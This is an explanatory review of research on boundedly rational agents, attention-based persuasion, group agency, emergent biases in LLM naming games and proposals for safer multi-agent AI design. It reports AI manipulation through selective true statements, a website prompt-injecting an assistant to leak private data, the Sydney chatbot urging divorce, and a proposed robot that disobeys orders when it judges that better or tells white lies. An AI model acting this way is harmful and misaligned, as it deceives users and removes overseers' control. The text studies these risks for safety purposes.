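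In longer games, Hyland's agents can have private beliefs about how the world works and preferences over whole histories. He criticizes earlier models of strategic bounded rationality for leaving out the beliefs agents use to plan. Economists have extended quantal response equilibrium to games with several moves and private information, so Hyland's most distinctive addition is that an agent's model of the world can be wrong.

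### Three ways to influence a limited agent

According to Hyland, someone who wants to influence such agents can change their beliefs, their preferences or their environment. The economic theory of Bayesian persuasion, which studies how to influence people with information, usually assumes that they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If people also resist changing their minds, the timing of the information matters as well as its content. Reassuring information can also reduce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with β = 1 and no habit, a player who becomes certain that the other will cooperate lowers her probability of cooperating from 0.23 to 0.12, because she now gains more by defecting.

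Rewards and punishments, the most familiar incentives, work through preferences. Hyland asks what could go wrong if a designer wrongly assumes that agents are perfectly rational. In the same game, one risk is that the designer sets the fine for defecting too low. A real fine of just over 2 points would make perfect reasoners always cooperate. At β = 1, players without a habit would cooperate only about 60 per cent of the time, and players who habitually cooperate one time in ten only about 20 per cent. Getting the players without a habit to 90 per cent would take a fine of about 4.1 points.

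A designer can also change the environment and leave agents to discover the change. For example, a council can install a speed bump without telling drivers about it, but drivers must notice the bump before it can slow them down. Hyland suggests studying how much information is lost between designer and agent.

He adds that designers' reasoning is limited too. For example, when governments have offered bounties for captured pests, people have started breeding the pests.

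### Influence through attention

Hyland's attention model concerns an influence on preferences that needs neither payment nor new information. Hyland, Kraus and Wooldridge, in *Salient Preference Dynamics*, set it out in a short paper, and the thesis has a longer version. The value of an option *x* to a person is

V(x) = s₁v₁(x₁) + s₂v₂(x₂) + …

Here v₁(x₁) is how much she values the option's first feature, and s₁ is the share of her attention that goes to that feature. The shares add up to one, and only the shares change from moment to moment.

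In their example, a student chooses between computer science and medicine. She values the expected salaries at 50 and 80, and the difficulty of the courses at 20 and 10, since medicine is harder. If she gives both features equal attention, medicine wins by 45 to 35. If she gives difficulty 80 per cent of her attention, computer science wins by 26 to 24. She prefers computer science whenever salary gets less than a quarter of her attention.

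They also prove that a person's preferences fit this formula if and only if they satisfy six axioms. The most distinctive axiom requires the difference in value between two options to change linearly as attention shifts from one allocation to another.

The thesis then adds an adviser who wants the student to choose a particular degree. The adviser knows how much she values each feature but not how she divides her attention, which varies at random around a personal tendency. He first asks her to compare pairs of options, choosing the pairs that will reveal most about that tendency. He then mentions selected features, and each mention makes her more likely to attend to that feature. If every division of attention between salary and difficulty is equally likely at first, she picks computer science with probability 0.25. If each mention counts as much as her initial tendency towards a feature,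 three mentions of difficulty raise the probability to 0.68.

The adviser cannot make every option the favourite by shifting attention between features. Suppose one option scores 1 and 2 on two features, another scores 2 and 1, and a compromise scores 1.1 on both. The compromise beats each of the others on one feature, but no division of attention makes it the favourite, because its overall score is always 1.1 and one of the others always scores at least 1.5. A computer can quickly check whether attention alone could make a given option win.

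Hyland demonstrates the method only in simulation, and the simulated student never suspects the adviser's motives. It would also be hard to confirm that a real adviser had changed only the student's attention. A student who hears about the workload three times may conclude that medicine is harder than she thought. The economist Conlon notes that many messages seem to tell people what they already know, such as that a famous soft drink is refreshing, which suggests that these messages work through attention. But he shows that researchers generally cannot identify the effect of attention from data on choices alone. Hyland and his co-authors cite a study in which real-time feedback on resource use cut energy consumption for the targeted behaviour by 22 per cent. That feedback also gave people new information, so the study does not isolate the effect of attention either.

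### AI systems that learn from people and persuade them

Many AI systems learn what people want from their choices or ratings. The usual assumption is that the people giving feedback are unbiased and "noisily rational", meaning that they choose the better option most of the time and err at random. David Lindner and Mennatallah El-Assady criticise this assumption in a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They want models that allow for differences between people, contexts and times.

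When agents act from habit, the usual assumption can lead a system to infer the reverse of their preferences. Suppose a system observes the habitual cooperators from the prisoner's dilemma at β = 1 and interprets their choices with the standard formula, which has no term for habit. It will infer that cooperating is worth 0.56 points more to them than defecting, when defecting is actually worth 1.64 points more. More data of the same kind would only increase the system's confidence in the wrong estimate.

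A system can also affect the preferences it is trying to measure by shifting a person's attention. If it discusses workload before asking the student to compare degrees, it is more likely to record a preference for computer science. Hyland's model assumes that comparison questions don't change what the student attends to, but describing two options can draw her attention to their features.

A system that learns to persuade could exploit this without making a false statement. El and Zou checked their models' messages for misrepresentation and disinformation. Those checks could miss a sales pitch whose statements are all true but selected to steer the customer's attention. Hyland warns that such influence could bypass people's awareness. He asks what separates legitimate persuasion from manipulation, and whether a system should treat a passing shift of attention differently from a lasting change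 in values.

His model can't be used to answer the first of these questions, because it doesn't define a correct division of attention to compare the student's choice with. He also models the weight she gives to difficulty as attention, but many people would say that someone who comes to care more about whether a course is easy has changed her values.

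## Groups as agents, and proposals for building AI systems

Hierarchical agency is the idea that agents can be made up of other agents and can belong to larger ones. Game theory treats each factory on the river as a single player, but a factory consists of managers and workers with their own aims, and it may belong to a larger firm that also has aims. Jan Kulveit, who co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems research group and worked with Hyland on free-energy equilibria, thinks alignment needs a mathematical theory of hierarchical agency.

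### Kulveit's missing theory

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Kulveit calls something an agent if describing it by its goals is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, while a physical description of the cat would be very long. By this test, firms, social movements and the competing desires within one mind can all be agents.

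Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. Kulveit thinks no equally good theory describes the relation between an agent and its parts. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences through voting and similar rules, goes from the parts to the whole, but it typically produces a decision or a contract, not another agent. It also offers no easy way to express that a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Market models allow influence in both directions, but Kulveit finds them too simple, partly because real traders also make deals outside the market.

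One of Hyland's test cases is a cult. The members approve of what they do and want what the cult wants, so a model based on utility functions shows no conflict. Yet he thinks they have lost some of their agency to the group. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, belonging to the group makes the members more capable. Members can also gain agency at the group's expense, and then the group weakens or falls apart.

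Kulveit gives two main reasons why this matters for alignment. One is that AI systems receive conflicting instructions. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, tried to convince a *New York Times* journalist to divorce his wife. Kulveit doesn't dispute that this was a failure, but points out that Microsoft had told the model to be engaging and that the journalist got a famous article. If nobody specifies how to resolve such conflicts, almost any behaviour is aligned with somebody's wishes. A more intelligent system might also discard some human preferences as foolish, as adults do with their childhood wishes.

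His other reason concerns institutions such as companies and states, which need human brains to function. This gives people bargaining power. If institutions shift more of their thinking to AI, they could keep functioning while people lose that power. Kulveit compared this to countries rich in oil or diamonds, which he expected to be less democratic on average because the state depends less on its citizens. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit replied that it may matter whether good institutions came first.

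The chatbot example needs less new theory than Kulveit suggests, since Microsoft could have ranked its instructions. The institutional problem is harder because no single designer is in charge of a whole economy.

### When does a group count as an agent?

Hyland gives his own version of the question at the end of his chapter on games, where he proposes looking for the conditions under which interacting agents come to share a prediction model and a preference model. One candidate is causal closure, which means roughly that facts about the group predict its behaviour as well as facts about every member would. Further conditions might lead the group to reduce the divergence between its two models, as a single agent does. Such a group would meet Kulveit's demand that the whole be the same kind of thing as its parts. But Hyland presents the proposal as a direction for research and calls the underlying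 question largely unsolved.

Preferences that fit a group's behaviour are too easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma at β = 1, two players without a habit each cooperate with probability 0.23, so both defect about 60 per cent of the time and both cooperate about 5 per cent. The formula for a single agent fits this pattern exactly if the pair, treated as one agent, values mutual defection 2.45 points above mutual cooperation, even though each player earns more when both cooperate. As with a single agent, such a preference explains something only if it also predicts what the pair will do when circumstances change.

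Another tempting idea is that agents who each minimise their own free energy will also minimise the group's total. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested this in simulated games with two or three players. The players did not know each other's payoffs. Each formed a separate belief about how likely every other player was to cooperate, and favoured actions with a low expected free energy:

G(a) = − expected utility of *a* − expected information gain from *a*

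The team calculated a group's total expected free energy by averaging G over each player's possible actions and adding up the results. The players began with 500 rounds of Chicken, in which defecting brings the highest reward if nobody else defects and the lowest if somebody does. As groups of three settled on one defector and two cooperators, the group's total rose because the two cooperators had ended up with the less rewarding action.

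The payoffs then changed to those of a Stag Hunt. A cooperator received 4 if enough players cooperated and 1 if they didn't, while a defector received 3 if everyone else cooperated and 2 otherwise. The team ran 50 trials of each version.

| Version of the Stag Hunt | Where the trials ended |
|---|---|
| Two players | Mostly with both cooperating |
| Three players, two cooperators needed | Always with all three cooperating |
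| Three players, all three needed | Always with all three defecting |
| All three needed, and defecting never pays more than 2 | Mostly with all three defecting |
| Two needed at first, all three later | Moved towards cooperation |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find it somewhat paradoxical that everyone cooperates when two cooperators are enough and nobody does when all three are needed. The starting point explains much of this, because each group came out of Chicken with two cooperators and one defector. If two are enough, the cooperators already get a payoff of 4, and the defector can go from 3 to 4 by joining them. If all three are needed, each cooperator gets 1 and can get 2 by defecting.

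These simulations show that the group's total does not always fall, but a group might still act as one agent with some other objective. They also suggest that a model of the group would have to include its history, because playing the easier game for a while helped players cooperate in the harder one.

In *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026) define a free energy for the group itself, based on the coalitions its members could form. They predict that a member's influence first rises and then falls as its senses become more precise, and they report confirming this in simulations of 50 neurons, 30 fish and 5 artificial learners. All three simulations use the same simple type of statistical model, and they provide no evidence about real neurons or fish.

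### How language models change each other's choices

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of language models playing a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. If the words match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five interactions and is instructed to maximise its own score. The agents nearly always reach agreement as a group, although they aren't told to.

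The team used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model) and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". Every group contained copies of one model. Running thousands of language models together would have cost too much, so the team recorded how likely each model was to pick each word given each possible memory. With two words and up to five remembered interactions, there are only 1,365 possible memories. The team then simulated groups from these records and checked that the results closely matched those of direct runs.

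In groups of 24, interaction had three kinds of effect:

- **Amplifying a bias:** Llama agents who initially leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than that lean alone would suggest.
- **Creating a bias:** GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- **Overturning a bias:** Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups favoured "gay".

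The outcome also depended on group size. GPT-4o groups agreed on "African" in 59.9 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72.0 per cent with 10, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. The outcome became certain at sizes ranging from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

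Small groups are less predictable because a few lucky matches early on can settle the outcome. In large groups, these accidents average out, and the outcome depends on how the model responds to its memories. This dependence on memory also makes reversals possible. The team measured an agent's preference before it had any memories, but an agent can start out favouring a word and readily abandon it after a few failures.

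Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. In their main experiment, the agents could exchange only single words. When the team let them add short explanations, groups still developed biases that grew with group size, but the team has not yet established whether reversals also occur when agents can explain themselves.

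The large groups come close to Hyland's idea of causal closure, because the researchers could predict the outcome from the share of agents with each possible memory, without tracking individuals. But a reliable outcome doesn't by itself show that a group has a goal. A ball reliably rolls to the bottom of a bowl, and explaining why doesn't require a preference model.

### Building AI from limited parts

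In their 2026 preprint on safe AI, Hyland and colleagues recommend building AI systems as groups of agents. They call an agent bounded with respect to a set of goals if limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions stop it from achieving all of them perfectly and without cost. A calculator, for example, is as good as it needs to be at arithmetic but can't prove theorems. In a bounded multi-agent system, designers deliberately limit several agents and control how they interact. The limits are meant to stop any one component from gaining enough ability, information and power to dictate to the rest.

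For example, if a company's AI assistant can read private data, browse untrusted websites and send messages, a malicious website could trick it into leaking the data. The paper recommends never giving one agent all three abilities.

The paper's central argument is that such limits can make agents easier to understand and steer. Engineers can check a narrow component against a short specification of what it may receive, produce and use. If something goes wrong, they can trace the failure to a component and repair that component without changing the rest. They can also read the messages between components, whereas the internal workings of a large model are hard to translate into human concepts. Designers of a system with many agents can also use voting rules, markets and other incentives. K. Eric Drexler had already proposed replacing one general AI with many bounded services. Hyland and colleagues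 put more emphasis on components that plan and respond to incentives.

They add that a limited agent behaves as if it faced an imaginary adversary, so it may do less damage than a perfect optimiser if its designers have specified its objective slightly wrong.

The paper relies on analogies with cells, firms, markets and scientific communities, and on other people's studies of AI systems; it has no experiments of its own. Some of these studies suggest that several agents do better on tasks that can be split up or that benefit from debate, while a single agent may do better when each step depends on the last. The analogies show that limited parts can achieve a lot together, but firms and markets also fail, sometimes because of how their parts interact.

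Hyland and colleagues respond to several objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Groups can behave in ways that are harder to predict than one model. | People can read the messages and logs, so groups may be easier to govern even if they are harder to explain. |
| Some tasks need general ability. | Use general agents or humans for those tasks, but don't make every component general. |
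| Useful abilities can also be dangerous. | Separate knowledge from authority, planning from execution, and proposals from approval. |
| The component that coordinates the others could become all-powerful. | Limit the coordinator too, or divide its job among several agents. |
| A single model is often more efficient. | Use one where a task benefits from it, and use a group where privacy or oversight justifies the extra cost. |

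The paper acknowledges that the reply about dangerous abilities is only partial. Its diagram of a safe system is based on the assumption that danger comes from having too much of one ability, such as planning. The paper adds that several modest abilities may be dangerous in combination, and it cites research on how attackers can misuse combinations of individually safe models.

The naming game is a useful test of the proposal. Its agents have only two words and five memories, and an observer can read every message. Even so, groups of GPT-4o agents developed a preference that no agent had at the start. Testing the agents one at a time, before they had any memories, would have missed it, and testing a group of three might have missed it too.

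On the other hand, the researchers could predict what large groups would do because the agents were so limited. If each agent had remembered ten interactions instead of five, there would have been about 1.4 million possible memories to check instead of 1,365. This supports the claim that limits make systems easier to understand, provided that people analyse the whole group at the size they plan to use. Hyland and colleagues do call for safety tests at several scales.

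Groups of identical agents raise a further problem, which the paper acknowledges in an appendix. Suppose three components check a piece of work, and each misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one error in a thousand. But if they always miss the same errors, the group does no better than a single checker. Components built on the same model, or trained on the same data, are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Mixing models might help, but Flint and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

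### Agents that learn what others want

Hyland also co-authored *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the single agent and suggests building AI systems that learn other agents' world models. Structure learning means working out from data which hidden things exist and how they affect each other. An AI system would use it to infer how a person sees the world from her actions and circumstances. In the paper's version of active inference, a world model also contains preferences, because it describes how things should be from the agent's point of view. A system that learned someone's world model would therefore also learn what she wants.

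They define harm by how improbable a person's data *d* (what she senses, does and has in mind) are under her own model:

harm = − log P(d)

Well-being is harm with the opposite sign. An experience with probability 0.9 under her model has a harm of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a harm of about 4.6. This definition works only if P represents what she wants. If P represents what she expects, a wonderful surprise counts as harm and a misery she is used to does not. Hyland's model avoids this ambiguity by keeping beliefs and preferences separate. The definition also gives the wrong answer for Kulveit's cult if the members have come to want whatever the cult wants, because their lives then match their models very well.

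Da Costa and colleagues use the definition to sketch Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Their robot chooses the action *a* that minimises

D(P(harm | a) ‖ P*(harm)) + E[−log P(o | harm)]

The first term, risk, measures how far the robot's predictions about harm are from a preferred distribution P*, in which low harm is much more probable than high harm. The second, ambiguity, is large when the robot's observations *o* are a poor guide to how the person is doing. A robot that minimises both should be cautious and ask questions before it acts.

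The formula can favour a dangerous action over a safe one, because the robot tries to *match* the preferred distribution, P*. Suppose P* gives probability 0.9 to no harm and 0.1 to serious harm. An action that certainly causes no harm has a risk of log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. An action with a 10 per cent chance of serious harm matches P* exactly, so its risk is 0. If the two actions are equally ambiguous, the robot picks the dangerous one. A designer can reduce this problem by making harm extremely improbable under P*, but a robot that minimised expected harm would not have the problem.

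The paper's simplest version for several people gives everyone the same preferred distribution. If that distribution falls exponentially, ten units of harm to one person count the same as one unit to each of ten people. Da Costa and colleagues say the choice of distribution is an ethical and social question that they do not try to settle.

Asimov's other two laws require a robot to obey orders and to protect itself, as long as this doesn't conflict with a higher-priority law. Da Costa and colleagues give no equations for these laws, but suggest that a robot would learn to obey because disobedience upsets people, and learn to protect itself because it can't help anyone if it no longer exists. The robot would still disobey an order if it judged that disobeying would make people better off. They conclude that people should limit what such robots can do until the robots have a superhuman understanding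 of what benefits humans, but don't say how anyone would verify that understanding.

The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet built structure-learning agents that can represent others whose world models differ from their own, and that it does not simulate the First Law. It also warns that an agent that understands others is not necessarily kind, since a competitor could use the same knowledge to manipulate people, and that even a benevolent system might tell white lies.

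The paper ends its discussion of alignment with an approach that doesn't require such understanding. Gut bacteria are mostly aligned with their host, though they presumably have no theory of its mind. Da Costa and colleagues therefore suggest designing agents that bring their surroundings closer to a free-energy equilibrium. The researchers associate this equilibrium with maximum well-being for each member of a group. But an equilibrium can leave every member worse off than cooperation would, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.
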